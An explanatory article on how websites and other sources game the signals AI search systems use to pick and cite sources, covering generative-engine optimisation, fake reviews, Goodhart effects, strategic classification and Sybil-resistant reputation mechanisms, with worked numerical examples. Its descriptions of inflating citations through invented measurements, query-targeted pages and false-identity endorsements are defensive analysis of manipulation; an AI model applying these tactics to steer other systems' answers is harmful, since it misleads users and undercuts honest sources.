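# How sources manipulate the signals by which AI systems decide whom to trust and cite

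## How an AI system can compute trust in its sources

AI systems that answer questions draw heavily on material that other people wrote, such as web pages, reviews, forum posts and forecasts. The person, site, account or organisation behind such material is its source. The system has to decide which sources to believe and which to cite, usually without being able to check their claims. When it tells a user how a drug trial ended, for example, it relies on the testimony of others, as people do for most of what they know. Companies, campaigners and fraudsters who want the system to repeat their claims therefore have a reason to find out how it chooses sources and to supply the signals it uses.

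One way to build such a system is for its designer to write a list of good sources, such as particular encyclopaedias and journals. The list contains the designer's reliability judgments, which are beliefs about which sources, or kinds of source, tell the truth. Anyone can inspect the list, and publishers can't get onto it by rewording their pages. But every user inherits the designer's mistakes and biases, new or obscure sources are left out until the designer hears of them, and the choice of sources nearly determines the answer to a contested question.

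A designer can instead compute trust by choosing features that a machine can observe and a rule that turns them into a score, without naming any reliable source. Each of these features is a procedural trust signal. For example, according to Google's guide to its ranking systems, PageRank uses the way pages link to each other and has been part of the search engine since it began. The rule can also be learned rather than written as a formula. When a language model chooses among pages, its training shapes which features affect the choice, and each of those features works as a signal.

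The signals fall into four families:

- endorsement by others, such as links, ratings, reviews and recommendations;
- agreement among sources, when the same claim turns up in several places;
- track record, which compares a source's past statements with what turned out to be true;
- presentation, meaning what the page itself displays: citations, statistics, tone, dates, named authors.

A source fully controls how it presents itself. Endorsement and agreement depend on other parties, unless those parties are what computer scientists call Sybil identities, which look independent but are run by one owner. A track record depends on how events turn out.

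### Goldman's five cues

People faced this problem long before machines did. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layman can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layman has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he trusts, so he cannot grade the experts by whether they get things right. Scientists who judge their colleagues can do that. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the layman might still use:

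1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
5. their past track records.

The match with the four families is close but not exact. Appraisals and credentials are endorsement, and agreement and track record appear on both lists. Arguments correspond to presentation, because a layman mostly cannot evaluate them and has to judge how the experts perform. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can tell whether they are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the layman has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman is much warier of speed and smoothness, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can have both without the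 knowledge. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it.

Agreement has a more precise weakness, which Goldman shows with probabilities. Let H be a claim and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The support that X's belief gives to H depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

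Y's agreement multiplies this by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X has a 0.8 probability of believing H when it is true and 0.2 when it is false. X's belief then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently, Y's belief also has a ratio of 4, and the two multiply to 16. If Y simply repeats X, Y's ratio is 1 and the total stays at 4, however many others repeat X too. Even a follower who repeats X only 40% of the time adds nothing, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong.

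A rule that gives full weight to every page that agrees with a claim assumes that the pages are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson may assume this until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, arguing that people who work in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third party. Goldman's argument is stronger on the web, where copying a page takes almost no effort.

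None of the four families covers a source's interests. Goldman thought an expert's interests were among the easier things for a layman to learn about, and he cited a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs: 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a web page seldom states who paid for it. A promotional tone may hint at a motive, but a writer can drop that tone while working for the same sponsor. A system reading pages will therefore often lack the cue that bears most directly on manipulation.

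Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all, and his explanation of how a layman can use them is relevant to machines too. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see the answer. A layman who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one himself. The inference is strong when a question has many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. But laymen often can't check track records. In Goldman's example, a juror has no chance to look up the records of the expert witnesses.

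Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and philosophers still dispute whether anyone can apply such cues well without already having expertise. An AI system is not quite a layman, because a language model brings knowledge from its training. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to rank products and services from retrieved snippets of text. For well-known things such as cars, 16% of the names it ranked appeared in none of the snippets. Swapping two names throughout the snippets moved the ranking by an average of 2.6 places for well-known things and 4.6 for obscure ones, such as family law firms in Toronto. Shuffling the order of the snippets without changing their text moved it nearly as much (2.3 and 4.2 places). The model may rely more on sources where it knows less, but much of the difference between well-known and obscure things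 may be instability in its rankings.

### The steps of AI search

These signals now affect the public mostly through AI search, in which a system retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer with citations. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages: the system rewrites the question, retrieves pages, reranks them, and writes the answer.

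Rewriting turns the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about new cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query about one drug and a conference. Google's version, called query fan-out, sends several related searches at once. For example, a question about a weedy lawn becomes searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. The system doesn't apply trust signals to pages at this stage, but the queries limit which pages can come up. A source that guesses the queries can write a page for each, which Google treats as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate its rankings or AI answers. Both of OpenAI's example queries contain a year, which probably favours pages that display a recent one.

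Endorsement has its clearest role at the retrieval stage, when a search engine fetches candidates. Google's generative features use its ordinary ranking systems, which consider links. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* also lists the expertise of sources among the factors, and adds that the weights vary with the query, so freshness counts more in searches for news.

A high Google ranking does not guarantee that AI systems will cite a site. Chen and colleagues asked Google and four AI systems 1,000 consumer questions like "best smartphones", then compared the sites each system cited with Google's top ten. They measured overlap as the number of shared sites divided by the number of distinct sites across both sets. The average overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and was only 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it used Google Search.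 Part of the gap may arise because AI systems reword questions before searching, which changes the results. The measure is also low whenever one set is much larger than the other.

A reranker then orders the retrieved pages and selects the few that the language model reads. Liu and colleagues write that it scores pages for relevance and credibility. It has to estimate credibility from inputs it can process, such as the text, the date, the site's address or a score from the search engine, so this is where a page's presentation starts to matter. Outsiders can say little more about commercial systems, because the companies disclose little about how they select pages. OpenAI says only that it uses "multiple factors" intended to help users find relevant and reliable information.

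The model then writes the answer and cites some of the pages it has read. Presentation again influences what the model uses, and so can agreement between pages, since the model may give more space to a claim that several pages repeat. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) simulated this last step by giving six language models two pages per question. The answers linked to only one of the pages about 86% of the time. The order of the pages and details such as a recent date or a stated price affected which page the model cited first.

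A source's track record has no obvious place in this sequence. Web pages do not normally carry a score for past accuracy, so a good record helps a source mainly through the links and reviews it has earned. Systems that score sources directly on past results are mostly found in other settings, such as forecasting sites, where someone later establishes the right answers.

### Why a citation is worth having

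An ordinary search gives users a list of sources to choose from, while an AI search system chooses the sources itself and presents their claims in a finished answer. A citation in that answer can also bring visitors to a shop or publisher, and Google tells site owners in its guide that these visitors may subscribe or buy. For someone with a political or commercial message, the citation may be worth having even if nobody clicks on it, because users read the message in the answer itself.

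Citations in AI search answers are scarce, and some sites hold a large share of them. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search platforms and found that the twenty most-cited sites on each platform received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. They warn that frequent citation does not show that a site is trustworthy. Publishers can still use citation counts to decide where to place their material.

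Search-engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice, changes pages, sites or links so that a search engine ranks them higher. Generative-engine optimisation (GEO) changes or places content so that an AI system retrieves, uses or cites it. Some advice on GEO is public. Vishwakarma and his co-authors, who work at the software company Sprinklr, published a checklist for marketing teams based on their results, and Google (2026) released its own guide in May. Companies also sell GEO services, and Liu and colleagues bought one package for $14. Publishers can track their results in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, which shows how often AI answers on a topic linked to their site. They can then change a page, check the figure and try again.

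### Goodhart's law and what a source can do

*Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who had made a narrower point about statistical regularities that governments try to use for control.

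*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail when it is used for selection, and two of them matter most for trust scores. The first occurs even when no source cheats. A source's score can be treated as its reliability plus noise. A system that cites only high scorers selects for both, so the sources it cites will on average be less reliable than their scores suggest. If reliability and noise are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a source that scores two points above average is on average only one point above average in reliability. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. The second occurs when somebody who knows which measure the system uses works on the part of the score unrelated to reliability, so that the system favours them.

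Some sources that try to raise their scores are not opponents. A source that wants more citations can become more reliable, display reliability it already has, or display reliability it lacks. A site that reviews vacuum cleaners, for example, might start testing the machines it used to describe from brochures. It might have tested them for years and only now begin to print the measurements, the date and the tester's name. Or it might test nothing and print invented measurements. Real testing gives readers better information. Honest display makes the signal more useful, because a reliable source now shows it. Invented measurements make the signal less useful and harm honest reviewers, whose real figures then count for less.

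In its guide, Google recommends honest practices such as correcting factual errors, writing from first-hand experience and organising pages clearly. It discourages "inauthentic mentions", which are endorsements with no real endorser behind them, and tells site owners that these help less than they might expect. Google has reason to say this whether or not it is true, so the claim needs independent testing.

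Sorting real cases is harder than the vacuum cleaner example suggests, because the same edit can be honest on one site and dishonest on another. The Sprinklr checklist advises writers to keep dates current and to replace hedging with claims backed by evidence. A new date is honest only if somebody has revised the page. Deleting "might" is fair if a test has settled the matter, but otherwise it makes the page less accurate while making it look better. A system cannot tell these cases apart by reading only the finished text. It needs outside evidence, or a reason to think that the fake would have cost more than it could earn.

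## When faking a trust signal pays

An invented measurement can look exactly like a real one on the page, but the two may have taken different amounts of work to produce. Economists have built a theory of signals on that difference. In 1973 Michael Spence modelled workers who use education to show employers how able they are. Education works as a signal in his model because studying is harder for less able workers, so abler workers find it worthwhile to study further. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give the general condition that each additional unit of the signal must be easier for a better sender to produce. If that holds, and whoever sets the rewards wants to favour better senders, the signal can reveal every sender's quality exactly.

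Suppose an AI search system cites any vacuum cleaner site with at least ten detailed reviews, and a citation is worth $500 to the site. A site that already tests machines can write up each review for $20, so it spends $200 and makes a $300 profit. A site that tests nothing has to pay a writer $100 per review to invent convincing measurements. It would spend $1,000 to earn $500, so it has no financial reason to fake the reviews. Any minimum from 6 to 24 reviews would still make faking unprofitable while leaving the honest site a profit.

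Now suppose a language model can write either kind of review for $1. Both sites spend $10 and qualify. If one site in four is honest, a site with ten reviews was certain to be honest before and now has a 25% chance of being honest. Requiring more reviews doesn't help, because real and fake reviews now cost the same, so any number high enough to deter the dishonest site also deters the honest one. If the costs had instead fallen to $1 for a fake review and 20 cents for a real one, requiring 600 reviews would still separate the sites, though few sites could find that many vacuum cleaners to review.

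The example also assumes that testing adds no cost for the honest site, which would test anyway. A site that tests machines only to earn the citation may pay more than its imitator, in which case the condition fails even without a language model. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) sees the same problem in science, where plausible papers now cost almost nothing to produce, which weakens every signal that relies only on the existence of content.

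### Anticipating how sources respond

Real sources differ by degrees and adjust to whatever rule the designer uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury, the designer, chooses a rule for classifying inputs. Contestant, the source, sees the rule and may change his input at a cost before Jury classifies him. Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original input, and should choose the rule assuming he will make the most profitable change.

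For example, suppose past data show that sites scoring at least 50 out of 100 on some signal are reliable. Raising the score costs $20 a point, and a citation is worth $200. If the designer sets the threshold at 50, every site that starts above 40 can profitably reach it. A designer who expects this sets the threshold at 60, which a site starting below 50 cannot profitably reach. The system again cites the right sites, but a reliable site that starts at 52 must now spend $160 on a citation it would have received for free if nobody had gamed the signal.

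This correction works because a point costs every site the same and the designer knows that cost. Hardt and his co-authors found efficient learning methods that come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error when costs are "separable", which roughly means that they split into one part that depends on where a site starts and another that depends on where it ends up. Without such restrictions the problem is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that the original work had already shown that finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. It proves a similar result for rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. No algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same. These are worst-case results, so a designer may still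 find a good rule for a particular system.

### Why a manipulable signal deserves less weight

A higher bar doesn't solve the problem when some sources are better at gaming than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes each agent by its natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging, and its gaming ability, which is how easily it can go beyond that. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. A search system may therefore learn more from a heavily optimised page about its owner's marketing budget than about its contents.

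Their other paper works out what the designer should do about it. The observed signal x is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the signal's natural level, which stands for the site's true quality, γ is the owner's gaming ability, m is how easily owners can manipulate the signal, and β is the weight that the designer's rule puts on it. The weight appears in the equation because owners game a signal more when it counts for more.

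Suppose m = 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Nobody games the signal before the designer uses it, so the weight estimated from past data is 1. Once the designer adopts that weight, gaming accounts for half the variation in the signal, and the estimate from fresh data falls to 0.5. At a weight of 0.5, owners game less and the estimate rises to 0.8. Adopting 0.8 lowers it to 0.61, and so on. The process settles at about 0.68, where the weight estimated from fresh data equals the weight already in use. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point.

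They prove that the best weight is even lower, about 0.59 in this example. Their formula gives an average squared error of 0.29 at that weight and 0.32 at the fixed point. The original weight of 1 gives an error of at least 1, which is no better than giving every site the same score.

The designer does better with a weight slightly below the fixed point. The fixed point makes the best use of the data that exist there, so a small cut wastes little information, and it improves the data straight away because owners game less. Beyond some point, further cuts waste more information than they save. When quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is never more than about 21% below the fixed point, although both weights fall towards zero as manipulation gets easier.

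The designer has to commit to the lower weight because using it creates a reason to raise it. At 0.59, site owners game the signal less, so it becomes more reliable and the weight that best fits new data rises to 0.74. If the designer raises the weight in response, owners game the signal more and the system drifts back to 0.68. A ranking model that engineers regularly retrain on new data could drift this way without anyone deciding to raise the weight. Site owners also have to expect the low weight to last, which is hard to arrange in AI search because they have to infer the weights from what gets cited.

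Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a bank that ignores part of the information in credit scores. If it is one bank among many, it loses out to its rivals, and borrowers keep gaming their scores for the other banks. They think a dominant search engine such as Google could gain from giving less weight to page elements that owners can optimise. Several AI search companies of similar size would each have less reason to do this, since publishers would keep optimising for the others.

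The advice to go below the weight suggested by past data has an exception. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that sellers who pay for fake reviews also cut corners on their products, so that gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated. Weak sellers then inflate their ratings most, which bunches the ratings together, so the designer may need a weight above 1 to spread them out. A weight above 1 helps only when manipulation is mild compared with the differences in quality. With a correlation of −0.5 and a spread in gaming one tenth of the spread in quality, the formula gives a best weight of about 1.035. Even when the best weight is above 1, it stays below the fixed point.

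### Taking the lowest of several signals

When there are several signals, Frankel and Kartik would shift weight towards those that are hard to manipulate, which requires the designer to know how manipulable each one is. Prost studies a rule without weights, in which a source's trust score is the lowest of its signals. He takes the idea from HIV treatment, where a mutation that defeats one class of drug leaves the virus exposed to the others.

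His main theorem assumes that every unit of a gaming action changes each signal by a fixed amount and has a fixed cost, all measured on the same scale. If some mix of gaming actions raises every signal by more than the mix costs, the attacker gains more the more he games, until the assumptions no longer hold. Otherwise, his gain cannot exceed the gap between his highest and lowest signals before he started gaming, so an attacker whose honest signals are all equal gains nothing.

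Suppose a site has 40 points for the number of its endorsements and 44 for the trustworthiness of its endorsers, and it can buy fake endorsements in batches. Each batch adds 3 points for number, subtracts 1 point for trustworthiness because the fake endorsers have poor records, and costs the equivalent of 0.2 points.

Under a plain average, each batch adds a point to the score. After twenty batches, the site has 100 points for number, the top of the scale, and 24 for trustworthiness. Its average has risen from 42 to 62, a gain of 16 after costs. Under the minimum rule, the first batch brings both signals to 43, for a gain of 2.8 after costs, which is within the theorem's limit of 4, the original gap between the two signals. Every further batch lowers the score, which would be 24 after twenty batches.

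Suppose the site can also buy endorsements from old accounts with good records, which add 2 points for trustworthiness at a cost of 0.2. One purchase of each kind adds 3 points for number and 1 for trustworthiness, and costs 0.4 in total. Both signals rise by more than the cost, and the minimum rule no longer limits the gain. Prost stresses that no way of combining signals can make up for a bad choice of signals. The designer needs signals that are expensive to game, or signals chosen so that inflating one lowers another.

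A weighted average can also be safe. If the number of endorsements counted for a quarter of the score and trustworthiness for the rest, a fake batch would add nothing to the score. But to choose those weights, the designer would need to know how fake batches affect each signal, which the minimum rule doesn't require. The minimum rule also makes trial and error harder for an attacker whose signals start out equal, because the score doesn't rise until all of them do. Under an average, each partial success raises the score, so the attacker can improve the attack step by step.

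### Simulated attacks and their price

Prost applied the rule to MagMell, his design for an open network where researchers publish papers and readers assess them afterwards. An author's score depends mainly on recognition from other researchers, such as citations. Other signals act as screens, which lower the score only when an account looks abnormal, such as when almost nobody cites its papers or its endorsers are not widely trusted. He tested three attacks on artificial populations of 3,000 honest accounts: a flood of machine-generated papers, recognition from fake (Sybil) identities, and recognition from a ring of colluding members with ordinary standing.

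For a newcomer with one strong paper, the attacks changed the account's rank by the following amounts, in percentage points. The geometric mean multiplies the signals and takes a root, so one low signal reduces it more than it would reduce a plain average.

| Attack | Minimum | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 |
| 20 generated papers | −51.4 | −8.0 | −33.7 |
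| 20 Sybil recognitions | −60.0 | +14.6 | −25.9 |
| 400 Sybil recognitions | −61.8 | +42.0 | −16.0 |
| 20 ring recognitions | −48.3 | −15.3 | −38.4 |
| 400 ring recognitions | −61.8 | −10.7 | −42.9 |

Under the minimum rule, every type of account tested lost between 15 and 62 points in attacks with at least 20 papers or recognitions. Small floods still produced a slight gain before costs, because the screen has to let through honest authors with a few uncited papers. The plain average did worst against Sybil identities, since the extra recognition outweighed the low trust of the endorsers.

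This protection makes honest accounts' scores less accurate. The rank correlation between their scores and their true quality was 0.51 under the minimum rule, compared with 0.57 for the geometric mean and 0.62 for the plain average. When recognition was a poor guide to quality, the correlation fell to 0.31 under the minimum rule and 0.49 for the plain average. The minimum rule uses only an account's lowest signal, so one unlucky signal can give a good researcher a low score. About 5% of honest accounts lost at least ten rank points to a screen. In a more varied population, this happened to 9.5% of accounts with unusual but legitimate habits, such as fast reading or bursts of activity, and to 3.5% of the others.

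The screens can also fail against a large group. In a separate simulation, 5% of authors formed a coalition and endorsed one another. Without screens, the coalition ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality. Screens that flagged the most abnormal 2% of accounts reduced this lead only to 34 points, because most of the coalition was not in that 2%. Adding a fixed limit on how much recognition authors could return to those who had recognized them put the coalition 27 points below honest authors.

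All the data are synthetic, and nobody has built MagMell. The attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker would look for the best mix of actions. Prost therefore does not claim that the minimum is better than the geometric mean, which ranked honest accounts more accurately and also made every tested attack lose rank.

Fakes must still be penalized under the minimum rule. Recognition is the lowest signal for 93% of the simulated honest accounts, and for them the penalty for each fake must be at least as large as the amount it adds to recognition. Prost estimates that amount at 0.15 to 0.53 rank points for a generated paper, 0.25 to 0.91 for a Sybil recognition and 0.49 to 1.56 for a recognition from a ring. The highest figures are for newcomers, whose short records are the easiest to change. Converting these points into fees or other penalties would require knowing what a higher rank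 is worth to an attacker, which the simulations do not measure.

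## Sybil attacks, in which one owner runs many identities

Suppose ten honest people rate a website 2 out of 5, and its owner opens n extra accounts that each rate it 5. The average rating becomes (20 + 5n)/(10 + n), which reaches 4 at 20 extra accounts. A few extreme ratings have little effect on the median, or middle rating, but it protects against fake raters only while real ones outnumber them. Nine fake accounts raise the average to 3.4 and leave the median at 2, but a tenth moves the median to 3.5 and an eleventh moves it to 5.

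Obscure sites are the easiest to promote this way. If 1,000 honest people had rated the site, its owner would need 1,001 accounts to move the median to 5. An AI system that counts how many websites repeat a claim has the same weakness, because one owner can run many websites.

### Why cheap identities are hard to exclude

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers deal with each other directly. Such networks often give the same task to several computers to limit the harm one faulty machine can do. This precaution fails if one computer is posing as several. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can rule out Sybil attacks only if participants have equal resources and act in close coordination, conditions he considered unrealistic.

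Suppose the network gives every identity a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for one minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the weakest computer, so someone with a hundred times that computing power can pass as a hundred participants. The test therefore works only if participants have roughly equal resources. They must also take it at the same time, because otherwise a single computer could solve the puzzle for one identity and then start on the next. Neither condition holds on the open web, where owners have very different budgets and new sites appear at different times.

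A central authority could issue one certificate to each participant. According to Levine and colleagues, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attacks. About half the papers they surveyed either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. But the authority must ensure that nobody gets two certificates, and the survey notes that Douceur offered no method for doing so.

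New identities also let people escape the consequences of what they did under old ones. Suppose a website earns $50 a month from citations, and a company offers its owner $500 to publish one false recommendation that will ruin the site's reputation. If the system cites new sites from their first day, the owner can take the money, abandon the site and open another without losing any citation income. To remove the profit, the system has to withhold citations from every new site for at least ten months. Honest newcomers have to wait too, because the system cannot distinguish them from returning cheats.

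Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that poor treatment of newcomers is hard to avoid when people can easily change their names. In their model, a large population of players repeatedly meets at random. Players have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, and no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. If players never made mistakes, the community could instead deter betrayal by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after a single instance, but in the model somebody would soon trigger that threat by accident.

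Friedman and Resnick propose giving people free names that they cannot replace, which standard cryptography makes possible. Someone must still ensure that each person gets only one name, which is again the problem of certification. Where people can replace their names, Prost argues that a new identity must be worth less than a damaged one, since otherwise anyone with a poor score would start again. The influence limiter, a defence based on track records, similarly makes new raters earn their influence.

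### Rules that treat every identity alike

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can prevent false identities from manipulating it. A symmetric function calculates reputation only from the pattern of endorsements, regardless of the names attached to them, so nobody starts with an advantage.

The proof works by copying. Suppose Anna has the highest score in a network and Mark, the attacker, has a lower one.

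1. Mark creates a new identity for every member of the network, including a copy of Anna.
2. He makes the copies endorse one another exactly as the originals do. If 40 members endorse Anna, 40 copies endorse her copy. No endorsements connect the copies to the originals.
3. Now imagine swapping the name of every original with that of its copy. The pattern of endorsements stays the same.
4. A symmetric function ignores names, so it must give Anna and her copy the same score.
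5. Mark owns the copy, so one of his identities now ties with the top member, although no honest member has endorsed it.

With two copies of the network, Mark would hold two of the top three places. The attack improves his rank but doesn't necessarily raise his raw score. If all scores must add up to a fixed total, adding one copy may halve everyone's score. The only symmetric functions that resist the attack are useless ones, such as a function that gives everyone the same score.

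The proof shows that no symmetric function can guarantee resistance to Sybil attacks. Nobody could copy the whole web, but smaller artificial networks can also work, as link farms did against PageRank, which is symmetric in its basic form.

Some asymmetric functions resist this attack. They start from a seed, a source trusted at the outset, and measure how strongly each identity is connected to it. The copied network has no connection to the seed, so all its members score zero. The designer has to choose the seed, which makes the system less neutral.

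One such function is maximum flow, which treats endorsements as pipes of different widths and scores an identity by how much could flow to it from the seed. If honest members endorse Mark with a total width of 3, none of his other identities can score more than 3, however much they endorse one another. Another function, hitting time, uses a random walk that starts at the seed, moves along endorsements and has a fixed chance of stopping at each step. An identity's score is the probability that the walk reaches it. If honest members endorse only Mark's main identity, the walk can reach the others only through it, so none of them can score higher than it does.

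Personalised PageRank also starts its random walks at a seed, but it can still be manipulated because it counts every visit instead of only the first. Mark can exploit this by creating a second identity and having the two endorse only each other. If a walk has a 40% chance of stopping at each step, one that reaches the pair makes an average of 2.5 visits to it, compared with one visit to a single identity that endorses nobody.

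### When every false identity can earn something

Maximum flow limits the score of each identity but not their total. If Mark's main identity has a score of 3, he can create 100 others that each score 3. The extra identities may not matter to someone promoting a single website, but they matter a great deal if each one can earn a reward, or if the system treats agreement among well-scored sources as evidence.

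*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies networks in which participants do work for one another, such as sharing files. Participants use scores to decide who has contributed enough to deserve help. Suppose Mark has done 10 units of work for Ida, so she gives some weight to his reports. He creates several identities and tells her that each has done 10 units of work for him. If Ida believes him, each of them can get work from her.

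Seuken and Parkes proved that such an attack always exists if a scoring mechanism meets four conditions:

- participants with no recorded work have no effect on other people's scores;
- names do not matter;
- one favourable report can raise a stranger's score above the default;
- nobody can gain by misreporting their own transactions.

The argument resembles the copying proof. Suppose a real stranger works for Mark, Mark reports the work truthfully, and the stranger's score rises enough for Ida to help the stranger. An identity that Mark has just invented looks exactly like the stranger did before the work. Since names don't matter, the same report about the invented identity must also raise its score enough for Ida to help it, even though no work has been done.

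Ten years later, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the proof had left out the work Mark had to do for Ida before she would listen to him. Once that work is counted, a single false identity brings him only a limited return, so the theorem's conditions do not guarantee an attack with unlimited returns. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them.

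The theorem holds again with the extra condition that adding a second false identity does not lower the score of the first. Mark then does a fixed amount of work once and creates as many identities as he likes, each of which keeps its score, so the ratio of what he gains to what he has contributed grows without limit. A chain of identities, each vouching for the next, has the same effect if scores do not fall along it. Both conditions are common in existing mechanisms, including BarterCast, a maximum-flow system for file sharing.

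Seuken and Parkes had by then published a version that counted the initial work. Their 2014 paper, *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, distinguishes two ways trust can pass from one participant to another. Under strong transitive trust, Mark can pass on Ida's trust to any number of people he vouches for. If the mechanism also ignores names and gives nobody a reason to misreport, Mark can gain without limit. Under weak transitive trust, the mechanism only has to let him pass it on to one person, which makes a defence possible. Ida keeps a balance for Mark that rises by one for each unit of work he does for her and falls by one for each unit she does for someone he recommends. When the balance runs out, she stops acting on his recommendations.

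Mark can still make a limited profit, because his false identities can spend that balance without lowering his own score. Seuken and Parkes show how to prevent this by deducting the work from his own score as well. But then an honest participant loses something by recommending a good newcomer, and may prefer to say nothing. No mechanism of this type can pass on trust, encourage truthful reports and rule out even limited profits from false identities at the same time.

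Another defence in the 2011 paper recalculates every score with each possible group of up to K identities left out, and keeps the lowest result. This prevents unlimited gains from attacks with K or fewer false identities. With K = 2, it might deter someone who has one internet address at home and another at work but would have to pay for a third. But it also ignores honest newcomers until more than two people have reported on them. Seuken and Parkes note that in a network where people meet at random, the chance of having K reports about someone falls exponentially as K rises.

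Stannat and colleagues instead limit how scores can grow. Among other conditions, several identities recommended by the same participant may not score more in total than one would have scored alone, and the total along a chain must stay finite. These limits prevent unlimited gains in reputation but still allow limited ones. They also disadvantage honest participants, because if a respected member recommends five good newcomers, the five have to share the score that one of them could have had alone.

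*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) turned these limits into adjustable settings. One is the chance that a random walk stops at each step. If it is 40%, a walk that has reached Mark takes on average no more than 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, or 1.5, further steps. Under hitting time, the identities reachable only through him can therefore have a combined score of at most 1.5 times his, however many there are. A second setting lowers the score of any participant whom nearly all walks reach through the same intermediary, since false identities usually depend on their owner's few real connections.

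The MeritRank paper reports tests on about three years of forum activity by 2,057 users of MakerDAO, an online organisation that runs a cryptocurrency project. In each simulation, one of the ten most reputable users became an attacker and added false identities every week. Both settings limited the attacker's gains, and random-walk scores resisted the attack better than maximum flow. Making old endorsements fade with time increased the gains, because the attacker could keep supplying new identities with fresh endorsements.

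The evidence for the second setting is not entirely clear, because the paper reports that a value of zero eliminated the attacker's gains, but zero switches the penalty off in its formula. The penalty also falls on honest newcomers whom only one established member knows. Nasrulin and colleagues found that the penalty changed scores less than stopping the walks early did, but they measured the average change across all users, which can hide a large loss for a few newcomers.

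They also conjecture that no reputation system can simultaneously resist Sybil attacks, do without trusted parties and cover every kind of contribution. For instance, cryptography can prove that a computer has stored a file without anyone having to trust the computer's owner. No comparable proof exists for the quality of a product review, so a system that judges reviews has to rely on trusted parties or on feedback that false identities can supply.

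### Making identities costly

A per-account fee can deter Sybil attacks because an attacker needs many accounts, while an honest person needs only one. In the opening example, suppose a median rating of 5 earns the site a citation worth $500. The owner needs 11 accounts, so a fee of $46 each would make the attack unprofitable. But few people would pay $46 to rate a website. If the site had 1,000 honest ratings, a fee of 50 cents would be enough. Fees therefore work best where many people rate sites and worst on obscure topics, where honest raters are already scarce. The owner can also reuse the accounts to promote other sites, so the fee has to exceed what an account can earn over its lifetime.

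Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, calculate the incentive when identities share a reward equally. A participant who runs x identities while the others run y earns

Rx/(x + y) − cx

where R is the reward and c is the cost of each identity. In their example, the reward is 10, an identity costs 0.1 and the others run three identities. One identity earns 2.4 and two earn 3.8. The formula reaches its peak at 14 identities, which earn about 6.8. To make a second identity unprofitable, the cost would have to be at least 1.5. An honest participant would then pay 1.5 to receive a share of 2.5.

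They also study rewards that shrink as more identities join, which can remove the incentive to create extra identities even if they are free. A participant who adds a second identity has two shares, so each share has to fall by at least half. With a starting reward of 10, four honest participants would receive at most 1.25 each, or half the starting reward in total, and ten would receive about 0.02 each. Honest participants receive this little because the rule treats a crowd of honest people the same as one person with many accounts.

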